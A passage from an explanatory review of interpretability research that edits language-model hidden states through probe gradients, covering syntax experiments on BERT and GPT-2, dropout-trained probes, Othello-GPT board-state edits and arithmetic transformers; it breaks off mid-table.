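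Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied the same kind of edit to GPT-2, which reads from left to right. Their sentences began with phrases like "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be the object of "left" or the subject of the next clause. They used three kinds of probe to predict how a parser would build the syntax tree word by word. Edits shifted GPT-2's predictions in the expected direction with only one of the probes, a small network that chooses the next parsing step from the hidden states of two words. In layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, these edits raised the likelihood of continuations in which "the party" is a subject about eightfold on average, but the researchers describe their effects as small in absolute terms.

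One of the two unsuccessful probes was based on Hewitt and Manning's tree distances. We therefore can't assume the conclusion that BERT uses distances applies to GPT-2, although the models and probes also differ in other ways.

Eisape and colleagues also measured continuations that fit both readings and continuations that fit neither, a control the BERT experiment lacked. An edit that changes only the reading should affect these continuations the same way whichever reading it targets. The effects on them were harder to interpret than the main result, so the edits may have changed more than the reading.

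Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about next-word prediction without using a probe's gradient. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features in the small model Pythia-70m that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Turning these features on or off reversed which reading of an ambiguous sentence the model's predictions favored, while changing the same number of random features did not.

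Features for both readings were active in ambiguous sentences. If BERT also represents both readings at once, an edit may change the balance between them rather than replace one with the other.

Hanna and Mueller also tested a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, on follow-up questions. Changing the features that influenced its next-word predictions had little effect on its answers about the same kinds of sentence. So a model may well use sentence structure to predict words but hardly use it to answer questions. The first BERT results suggested this too, though they didn't hold up for BERT itself.

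### Are the edited states adversarial examples?

If the edits work like adversarial examples, the probe might output a new tree that the hidden states don't really encode. Tucker and colleagues mainly reply that both of their target trees are valid for the sentence, and that they look for edits that change the model's prediction as well as the probe's.

The first reply fits a distinction Freiesleben (2020) makes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision, such as the higher salary that would have secured a loan. The same optimisation can produce counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but only adversarial examples have to be misclassified, so a classifier that never made mistakes would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial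 examples.

However, the probe classifies hidden states, not sentences. Both trees are valid for the ambiguous sentence, but that doesn't settle which one the edited states encode. The states might still encode the singular reading in all the information BERT uses, with a small change that affects only the probe. The probe's plural tree would then be wrong about those states. Freiesleben also points out that an unrealistic input may have no correct label, and this could be true of a hidden state that BERT would never produce.

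A person can see that a photograph still shows a turtle when a classifier labels it "rifle", but nobody can inspect a hidden state this way. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the changed features mean to people. On their view, explaining a deep network requires a way to interpret its hidden layers. The names of the two trees describe what the researchers aimed for, and showing that the edited states have the same meaning for BERT requires separate evidence.

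The second reply provides some of that evidence. The optimiser minimises only the probe's loss, without using the model's prediction. If an edit affected only the probe, we would have no reason to expect "were" to become more likely when the target is the plural tree and less likely when it is the singular one. These opposite effects are the paper's best argument against treating the edits as mere attacks on the probe.

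Some kinds of shortcut are still possible, though. An adversarial example made for one model can also work on another, and the probe here learned from the same hidden states that BERT's later layers use. The probe and those layers might both respond to a feature that usually accompanies a certain structure. For example, two nouns joined by "and" normally take a plural verb, so the coordination edit could have strengthened a general signal for "plural" without changing the tree. The NP/Z results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the choice between an adverb and a noun doesn't depend on number. But a simpler feature, such as whether "the book" is a subject or an object, could explain those results without a representation of the whole tree.

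The edited states may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike those BERT produces on real sentences, and the paper doesn't measure how close they are. Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim researchers want to make. The BERT experiment supports the claim that the later layers can respond to the edited features. It gives weaker support to the claim that BERT relies on those features when it reads ordinary sentences, because the edited states may lead to the same words through a different pathway.

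The researchers' scoring method could hide this kind of damage. Suppose "was" and "were" each have a probability of 0.4 before an edit, and the edit lowers these to 0.001 and 0.003. The plural share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 75%, although nearly all of the probability has moved to words that aren't on the list. Reporting the total probability of the candidate words would reveal this. The NP/Z list is somewhat safer because it includes likely predictions from the edited model.

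The reconstructed trees are also weaker confirmation than they seem. The paper doesn't mention checking them with a separately trained probe. If the same probe guided the edit and reconstructed the tree, its agreement with the intended reading shows only that the optimisation worked.

The test should require the predicted change in the model's output, not just any change. In models trained on arithmetic, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found that edits changed the answers, but not to the predicted values. The BERT experiment does better by this standard, because its two edits favoured the expected words.

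Tucker and colleagues call their work an initial step and recommend developing more probes that focus on different features. They also expect that more sophisticated techniques than their gradient-based method could generate hidden states that produce more interesting counterfactuals.

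## Redundant encodings and probes trained with dropout

In the first BERT study, edits with depth probes had no consistent effect, and the question-answering model did not respond to edits with any probe. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues argued that such results can be false negatives. A hidden state may hold the same information in several places, and a probe may learn to read it from a different place than the model does. To deal with this, they changed how they trained their probes, and both results changed.

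### How an edit can miss

Suppose a hidden state contains two identical copies of a sentence's parse, and the model's later layers use only the first. A probe can predict the parse equally well from either copy, so it may learn to use only the second. The gradient of the probe's loss is then zero for the first copy, so the edit changes only the second. This changes the probe's prediction but not the model's output.

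Suppose the two copies, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are single numbers, each 1 for the plural parse of the sentence about the falling dog and −1 for the singular parse. The probe outputs $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, which should equal 1 or −1. Since $z_1 = z_2$ in every real state, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The table shows an edit from (−1, −1) towards the plural parse with two such probes.

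| Probe's weights | Edited state | Probe's output | What the model reads ($z_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1, plural | −1, singular |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1, plural | 1, plural |

Editing one copy can also fail when the model uses both. If the later layers predict "was" whenever at least one copy is −1, then (−1, 1) still gives "was". Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Removing just one rock would not save the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

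Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact situation in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so changing one of them still has a measurable effect. Researchers have better evidence for backup components, which take over only when an experiment disables the primary ones.

Accurate probes have also found an encoding in BERT that the model does not use. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to read singular or plural from nouns and from verbs, then erased the directions the probes had found and tested verb agreement. The probes were nearly perfect on both nouns and verbs, but they used different directions for each. Agreement did not suffer when the verb directions were erased from the subject noun or the noun directions from the masked verb.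 A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also read number almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the masked verb had little effect.

Erasing number from the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, because after that layer BERT had already passed the information on to other words. An edit to the noun at layer 10 could therefore fail even if its direction was right.

### Masking the probe's inputs

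To fix this, Tucker and colleagues put a dropout layer in front of the probe. During training, the layer sets a random fraction of the hidden state's numbers to zero, chosen anew for each batch. A probe that relies on one copy of the parse fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so a probe that uses both copies does better. The idea came from imagining many probes, each trained on a different subset of the numbers, that together would have to use everything informative. One probe with dropout approximates this. The researchers turn dropout off when they edit hidden states.

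Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out why masking spreads the weights. For a linear probe with squared error, masking a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs (and scaling up the rest to compensate) is on average the same as adding a penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for each training example is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2.$$

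In the two-number example, with half of the inputs masked, the penalty is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 1 for the weights (0, 1) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The two probes were equally good without masking, but with masking, training favors the one that reads both copies. That probe's gradient is the same for both numbers, so the edit changes both by the same amount.

The penalty also shrinks the weights. The best probe in this example has weights of 1/3 each, so its output for a real plural state is only 0.67. An edit that continues until the output reaches 1 ends at (1.5, 1.5), further than any real input would take the state. The probes in the BERT experiments have several layers and might compensate for this, but the example is a reason to check how far edits made with dropout probes move the hidden states.

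### Does BERT store the parse redundantly?

The two-copy example matters only if real hidden states also encode information redundantly. Tucker and colleagues looked for such redundancy using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit here is the nat, and identifying one of $k$ equally likely values takes $\ln k$ nats.

They took hidden states of 768 numbers from layer 4 of three BERT models and split each state into its first 384 numbers and its last 384. They then estimated how much mutual information each half, and the whole state, shared with a word's depth in the parse tree.

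| Model | First half | Second half | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The first half of the masked-word model's states holds an estimated 2.2 nats of information about depth, the second half 2.6, and the whole 2.7. If the halves held entirely separate information, the whole would have at least 4.8 nats, so they seem to share much of their information about depth.

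However, these numbers are estimates from MINE, which trains a neural network to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. If the estimate falls further below the true value for the whole state than for the halves, separate information can look redundant. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found this kind of error when they gave MINE and similar estimators parts of two independent images. The estimate should have been twice that for one image, but when the visible parts were large, it was close to the estimate for one.

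That problem is less serious for word depth. A hidden state can't carry more information about depth than depth itself contains, and 4.8 nats would require at least 120 different depths, far more than ordinary sentences have. So the true value for the whole state must be below 4.8, however poor the estimate. The comparison could still mislead if the estimates for the halves are too high, which is possible because the method calculates its bound from a limited sample. The result is good evidence of redundancy but not proof, and it doesn't show which copy BERT's later layers read.

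### What changed with dropout

The new tests used a smaller BERT than the 2021 study did. The tests of the masked-word model used 243 sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall" and 150 in which the gap takes an adverb or a noun. All probes had three layers, and Tucker and colleagues trained each one five times from different random starts. They stopped each edit once the loss reached a chosen threshold, rather than waiting for it to stop falling.

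Probes trained without dropout largely reproduced the earlier contrast between distance and depth probes in the masked-word model. When dropout masked 40% of their inputs, both kinds of probe had much larger effects. So the earlier failure of depth edits does not show that BERT represents structure only through distances.

The edits also affected the question-answering model. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits towards one parse raised the probability that the model's answer started at the first noun phrase, and edits towards the other lowered it. At layer 2, edits made with ordinary distance probes shifted this probability by at most 2%, compared with about 20% for probes trained with half of their inputs masked. The effects were smaller for sentences with a relative clause ("the women and the men who were desperate") and for those about the boy with the telescope.

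Besides adding dropout, the 2022 study used a smaller model and many new sentences, and it allowed up to 100 training passes through the data, compared with 30 in the 2021 study. Even without dropout, distance probes now had a small effect on the question-answering model, and this effect shrank when the researchers went back to 30 passes. But they also compared probes that differed only in dropout, and dropout consistently increased the effect.

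The dropout probes were worse at parsing, so better parsing can't explain their larger effects. In the first BERT study, the more accurate probes also produced the stronger edits, but that pattern did not hold here.

As in the first study, the size of the edits could explain some of the difference. Tucker and colleagues compared probes at the same loss threshold, and the two-number example shows that a dropout probe may need a larger edit to reach the same output.

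### Two models that did not respond

Tucker and colleagues also tested two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for one included HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other. One test pair was "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". At dropout rates from 0 to 90%, the edits shifted the predicted probabilities by at most 1%.

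They report no evidence that either model uses syntax. But an effect would have been hard to detect, because both models answered that the second sentence follows from the first for every pair. When a model is nearly certain of an answer, an edit can change something the model uses without visibly changing the answer's probability.

A second test used 486 pairs from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The model without HANS training was right 50% of the time because it always predicted entailment. Injecting the correct parse didn't change this, although accuracy had plenty of room to improve, so this is better evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probes detect. The model with HANS training was already right 99% of the time, and a correct parse could hardly raise that. Injecting a wrong parse to see whether accuracy fell would have been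 more informative for this model.

### Improving answers by injecting a parse

Since the question-answering model responded to edits, Tucker and colleagues tried to correct its mistakes by editing its states. They wrote 288 prompts like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet, whereas "were" would make it the keys. They edited the states at layer 4 towards the correct parse, which they took from the template that generated the sentence.

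The edits improved the model's answers, and probes trained with more dropout typically helped more. The study shows the size of these gains only in a graph, but it gives numbers for a small validation set that the researchers used to choose the layer. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that has a maximum of 100. At layer 4, the best score was 73.4 without dropout and 75.8 with masking rates of 10, 20 or 30%.

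As with the LSTM, this is a corrective edit. The parse nearly reveals the answer, since it links "which was green" to the cabinet. The test shows that the model can use such a hint, but it gives weaker evidence about how the model answers without one.

The probes with the highest dropout made answers worse again when the edits continued to the lowest loss thresholds. Tucker and colleagues suspected that these edits produced off-distribution states but did not test this. Validation scores fell similarly at a moderate masking rate of 30%. At layer 4, F1 was 75.8 when the edit stopped at a loss of 0.3 and 67.2 when it continued to 0.05. This is consistent with dropout probes pushing the state too far.

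### When an edit changes too much

Tucker and colleagues want the probe to use everything in the hidden state that is informative about syntax, because this must include whatever syntactic information the model uses. But it may also include features that only accompany a certain parse, such as the general "plural" signal that could explain the earlier results with the falling dog. Dropout encourages the probe to use these features too, so it reduces the risk of missing something the model uses but increases the risk of changing something else that affects the output. Comparing edits towards two opposite parses doesn't solve this, since the accompanying feature would also change in opposite directions.

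An edit can also activate a normally inactive pathway, like the ones Liu and Chen planted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when researchers copy one direction of a hidden state from input A to input B. Suppose the first number differs between the inputs, 1 for A and −1 for B, but later layers ignore it. The second number is 0 for both, but would change the output if it were not. Now copy the direction that mixes the two numbers equally:

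$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The difference in the first number has carried over to the second, and the output changes, even though the model does not distinguish A from B in either way.

A probe's gradient could do something similar if the probe has any weight on the second number. Dropout does not prevent this, because in Wager and colleagues' formula a number that is always 0 in the training data adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its weight. The weight could therefore keep its random initial value, and the edit would then change the dormant number.

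For these reasons, a larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of a hidden state to copy from another input. Copying the learned part often changed the output more than copying the whole state did. They attribute this excess to leaving out the rest of the state, which would have pulled the output back. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect the network itself produces, instead of rewarding it for larger effects.

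Training doesn't reward dropout probes for this, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison would still be useful. If copying the whole state from an unambiguous sentence shifted BERT's answer by 5%, a shift of 20% from a gradient edit would be too large to reflect BERT's normal use of the parse. Tucker and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Editing an unfinished parse in GPT-2

Eisape and colleagues also used dropout in the probes for their GPT-2 edits. They measured parsing accuracy with probes trained without dropout. They made the edits with a second set, trained with 40% of the inputs masked, because they found that heavy masking improved the results.

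GPT-2 cannot change the hidden states of earlier words, so the probes predict the steps of a parser that builds the tree word by word. The parser keeps a stack of words that may still need links. At each step, it links the top two words in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. After "Even though the band left the party", linking "left" and "party" makes "party" the object, while moving on still allows it to be a subject.

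The probe whose edits worked takes the hidden states $h_{s_1}$ and $h_{s_2}$ of the top two words and calculates the probability of each step $a$ as

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^\top\, \mathrm{MLP}([h_{s_1}, h_{s_2}]) + b_a\right),$$

where the MLP is a small network, and $e_a$ and $b_a$ are learned separately for each kind of step. The edit repeatedly applies $h \leftarrow h + \epsilon\, \nabla_h P(a \mid h)$ with a small step size $\epsilon$. This raises the probability of the desired step directly instead of lowering a loss. Eisape and colleagues made the edits before GPT-2 predicted the next word, one layer at a time, in the smallest GPT-2 and in the much larger GPT-2 XL.

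Edits towards each reading made the matching continuations more likely at several layers of both models. The largest effect was a roughly eightfold rise at layer 2 of the smaller model. The paper also gives this rise as 3 nats, but an eightfold rise is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats, and 3 nats would be a twentyfold rise.

Dropout did not make the other two probes work: the one based on tree distances, and the one that has no stack and draws on all the earlier words at once. The probe without a stack predicted the parser's next step best of the three, but its edits did not shift GPT-2's predictions as expected. Dropout can lead a probe to use all the copies of a property it can detect, but the probe's design still limits what it can detect.

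Hanna and Mueller doubt that a language model parses this way, and they object that the successful probe assumes a specific mechanism. They still trained probes of the same design on newer models and traced a probe's output back to the features behind it. These were the same features that influence the model's choice between the two readings. So even if the model has no stack, such a probe can read information that the model uses.

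## Changing the board state in a model trained on Othello

In the experiments on BERT and GPT-2, the researchers could predict which words an edit should favour, but not what the full output should be. Othello allows a stricter test because its rules determine every legal move on any board, including one a researcher creates by changing a disc. A short program can also work out the true board from the list of moves, so the probe's labels are exact.

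In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then turn to that colour. Suppose black is about to move and a row holds three white discs with an empty square at each end. Black can't play at either end, unless a move there encloses discs in some other direction. If the middle disc were black, both moves would be legal. So if a model uses the board to predict moves, editing its hidden state to change this disc to black should add both squares to its predictions.

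### Finding a board in a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT, with eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. It predicts the next square played from the list of earlier ones. It is never given the board or the rules, and it starts training with no information about which squares are neighbours. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on championship games, made an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time.

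The model had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes at each layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at layer 7. The same nonlinear probes misclassified at least 25% of squares when the network had random weights, so the low error rate was not just a result of the probes computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

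### Flipping one disc

To change one square, they make a gradient edit using the nonlinear probe's loss for that square, with the opposite colour as the target. They edit only the hidden state at the latest move, where the model predicts the next move.

Li and colleagues edit several layers in sequence, whereas the BERT experiments edited one layer at a time. They edit a chosen layer, let the model compute the next layer, edit the result with that layer's probe, and continue until the last layer. They do this because the hidden states at earlier moves still describe the original game, and attention keeps bringing information from them to the latest position. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe's output at layer 6 showed the old colour again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the model stopped restoring the old colour.

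Starting the edits at layer 4 worked best. Li and colleagues suggest that edits to earlier layers do damage because the board isn't reliably encoded there yet. If the edits start too late, the probe detects the new board, but too few layers remain to compute the new moves.

To score an edit, they count the $N$ legal moves on the edited board and take the $N$ squares the model ranks highest. The error is the number of illegal squares among these plus the number of legal squares missing from them. They tested 1,000 edits that produced boards a real game could reach and 1,000 that produced boards no game could reach.

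| Edited board | Average error without the edit | Average error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists have $N$ squares, so each illegal square on the model's list displaces a legal one, and a case with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means at most about 60 of the 1,000 cases had an error. In the other 94% or more, the model's top choices were exactly the legal moves on the edited board. For unreachable boards, this was true in at least 97% of cases.

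The loss specifies only the colour of one square, not which moves are legal. The model's own weights must therefore have turned the new colour into the right set of moves, and on unreachable boards the model could not have done this by recalling a game. Li and colleagues don't report a test with random edits, but chance is a less likely explanation here than for the LSTM's choice between two verb forms, because the edit has to remove and add the right squares out of 60.

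A ranking could miss damage, for example if much of the probability moved to illegal squares but the top moves kept their order. Li and colleagues also compared the model's full distribution with one that gives every legal move the same probability, which is the ideal prediction for random play. The results followed a similar trend.

One hidden state encodes all 64 squares, so an edit to one square might also change others. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to the other squares. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, so the penalty did not clearly help.

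### Latent saliency maps

The same edit can show which discs a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues take a move the model predicts, flip one disc in the hidden states, and record how much the move's probability falls. They repeat this for the other squares and colour the board by the results. They call the picture a latent saliency map because it shows how the prediction depends on the model's internal board rather than on its input moves.

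In the model trained on random games, the map usually highlights the discs that make the move legal, while in the championship model it highlights many other discs as well. This fits the training data, since strong players consider the whole board. The championship maps call for more caution, because that model's probes were wrong about at least 9% of squares and there is no computable set of good moves to check its edits against.

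The maps can also miss discs that contribute to a move. A move that encloses discs in two directions stays legal when an edit breaks one of the lines, so neither line appears important. This is the overdetermination problem from the two-rocks example. Similarly, when a move encloses several discs in one line, the map highlights only the first, because if a later one had the player's colour, the new disc would still enclose those before it.

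### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board is linearly readable with different labels, which mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule about enclosing discs is the same for each, so it only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

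The choice of labels can make a linear code look nonlinear. For one disc, let $m$ be 1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if

$$m\,t = 1$$

and white if the product is −1. If the hidden state contains $m$, a linear probe can easily recover "mine" and "yours". But no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives the colour, because "mine" means black on half of the turns and white on the other half.

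The error rates of the original linear probes fit this explanation. About 47% of squares hold a disc on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed every disc's colour would be wrong about 24% of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, made the same label change with a model they trained themselves. The table compares error rates, in per cent.

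| Layer | Linear, black/white (Li) | Nonlinear, black/white (Li) | Linear, mine/yours (Hazineh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board state by adding a vector instead of running gradient descent. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the linear probe's "mine" vector for that square, times a constant, to the hidden state at each layer they edited. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector. They scored the edits the way Li and colleagues did, again on 1,000 cases.

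| Change | No edit | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the difference between 0.12 and 0.10 comes from about ten cases, so the two methods work roughly equally well. The gradient edit worked even though its labels didn't match the model's encoding. In the simplified example, the gradient of $m\,t$ with respect to $m$ is $t$, so an edit towards black raises $m$ on black's turn and lowers it on white's. The nonlinear probe had learned to convert between the model's encoding and the labels, so its gradient included the conversion automatically.

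So a successful edit with a nonlinear probe doesn't show that the model's own code is nonlinear. Black and white seemed the obvious labels to people, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They also point out that whether a code is linear can depend on what the researcher calls the feature. A neuron that stores the square of a distance is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear one for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

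They found another linear feature, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting its vector for one such disc reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. The model therefore seems to use this feature too, although the edit worked less well than changing the disc's colour directly.

### How many layers to edit

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the hidden state, or that the model repairs its computation after an edit.

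Three of the researchers behind the original study return to the question in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). A complete edit at one layer would change the hidden states at every move, but the 2022 edits changed only those at the latest move. They note that single-layer edits still had some effect in 2022, and argue that the model may build and use its board across several layers, so controlling it may require edits at more than one.

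Hazineh and colleagues tested edits to a single layer. They took two possible next moves in a game, A and B, and ran the model on the game with move B. They then replaced one layer's hidden state with one that their probe decoded as the board after move A. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the model's scores for all moves after the edit and its scores when A was played, averaged over 50 games. They don't report error counts, so their results can't be compared directly with 0.12 or 0.10. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, even though the linear probe was 99.5% accurate there.

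Hazineh and colleagues also edited smaller models. A model with four layers and one attention head responded to the edits much like the full one. A one-layer model did not respond, although it chose legal moves about 95% of the time and its hidden states encoded the board linearly. The researchers conclude that this model doesn't use the board. However, a hidden state taken after the only layer goes straight to the output, so no computation remains that could turn an edited board into moves. The edit would probably fail even if the model had used a board inside that layer.

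Editing a single layer can work well if it is the right one. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that editing only layer 4 of an eight-layer chess-playing model succeeded 85.5% of the time. This was within 5% of the success rate for editing several layers, but the result was very sensitive to the choice of layer.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) provides the most direct retest of the gradient edit. They retrained the Othello model and scored edits on the squares whose legality should change. Their index is −1 when the predictions match the original board and +1 when they match the edited one. Without an edit, it was −0.93. Gradient edits repeated from a chosen layer onwards raised it to +0.83, and a single linear edit raised it to +0.82, so repetition isn't necessary in this model.

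The single linear edit worked best after layer 4 and failed from layer 6 onwards, and the repeated gradient edits succeeded only if they started before layer 6. An experiment in which Brodjian and colleagues prevented the model's last layers from reading earlier positions helps explain why. The model's loss rose by only 0.013 nats when they did this to the last two layers, by 0.076 nats for the last three, and by more than 0.25 nats for the last four. By about layer 5, then, the model has gathered most of what it needs from the game's history, and the later layers work out the moves from the current position's hidden state.

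### What repeated edits can show

Li and colleagues make their last edit after layer 8, when only the output layer remains. An edit there can't test how the model gets from a board to legal moves, because that computation is over. It could change the prediction only by acting directly on the moves' scores.

The late edits probably don't explain why the method works, because edits confined to the last layers failed in all three Othello studies that tried them. But Li and colleagues report no run in which the edits start at layer 4 and stop before the last layer, so their experiment doesn't separate the layers' contributions. The single edit by Brodjian and colleagues is better evidence, because the model then computed the new moves in its remaining layers without further edits.

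Repeating the edit also prevents the model from restoring the original disc. The result therefore shows what the model predicts when researchers hold a different board in place, not how much it relies on the board in an ordinary game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe recovers the whole board with the earliest at which the output layer would already give all the legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves were often available at an earlier layer than the whole board, so the model may use simpler cues when few squares are empty. Edits in the second half of the game still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model can respond to an edited board even in positions where it may not have needed the board.

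Other findings also suggest that the board explains only part of the model's behaviour. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability of illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of the game. They also describe earlier work on a model trained on championship games, which predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. A model that used only the board would predict the same moves in both cases.

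### Shared directions and other rules

Nanda and colleagues' probe has 192 vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these vectors share a simpler structure. Their probe scores state $c$ on square $s$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c,$$

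where $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for the state, and the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the hidden state. It was about as accurate as the linear probe with just over half as many parameters. To edit a disc, they exchange one state vector for another in $B$ and convert the change back into a change to the hidden state. Errors fell to nearly zero in 1,000 test cases, even when they changed several discs at once. But they edited every layer and tried ten strengths for each disc in each case, so if they report the best strength, the result is somewhat flattering.

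An edit can work even when its direction isn't quite the one the model uses. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, the second game deletes enclosed discs instead of flipping them and has a different rule for placing discs. The probe vectors for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, but vectors from one game changed predictions in the other almost as well as that game's own vectors did. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers and warn that this may push the model harder than necessary.

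But accurate probes don't guarantee that edits will work. Brodjian and colleagues trained new models on simpler versions of Othello that let players place a disc next to one of their own instead of enclosing a line, removed flipping, or did both. In the table, probe skill is the share of errors that a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state. The inverse map is a small network that produces a hidden state from a board, and its output replaces the model's hidden state at one layer.

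| Rules | Probe skill | Index, gradient edit | Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| New placement rule | 0.947 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| New placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| No flipping | 1.000 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

With standard placement and no flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The model therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately, and the failed edit is a correct negative result.

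With the new placement rule and no flipping, legal moves still depend on colour, but the gradient edit fails there too, possibly because no game with these rules can reach a board with a single flipped disc. Brodjian and colleagues therefore also swapped the colours of one black and one white disc, choosing cases where a real game could reach the result. The inverse map then scored +0.88, while the gradient edit remained at −0.94. So a hidden state that produces the right moves exists, but the probe's gradient doesn't lead to it. In this version of the game, a linear probe can read the board equally well from the raw list of moves, so the probe may have learned to use a record of the moves that the later layers don't use.

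## Failed edits in models trained on modular arithmetic

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick found that gradient edits can also fail in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Their paper, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, compares several methods for finding which quantities a network computes on the way to its answer. Gradient edits changed the probe's prediction but hardly ever made the model give the right new answer, although other methods gave good evidence that the model uses the edited quantities.

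### Two ways to reach the same answer

The first model has a single layer, an attention block followed by an MLP block. It receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and predicts $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. Each number is a symbol with its own learned vector, so the input doesn't encode that 20 is larger than 7. Lepori and colleagues trained the model on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it got all the others right.

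Because $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, the model could compute the answer in at least two ways. For $a = 20$ and $b = 7$, they look like this:

| Method | Intermediate variables, modulo 113 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | $a^2 = 61$ and $-b^2 = 64$ | 61 + 64 = 125, remainder 12 |
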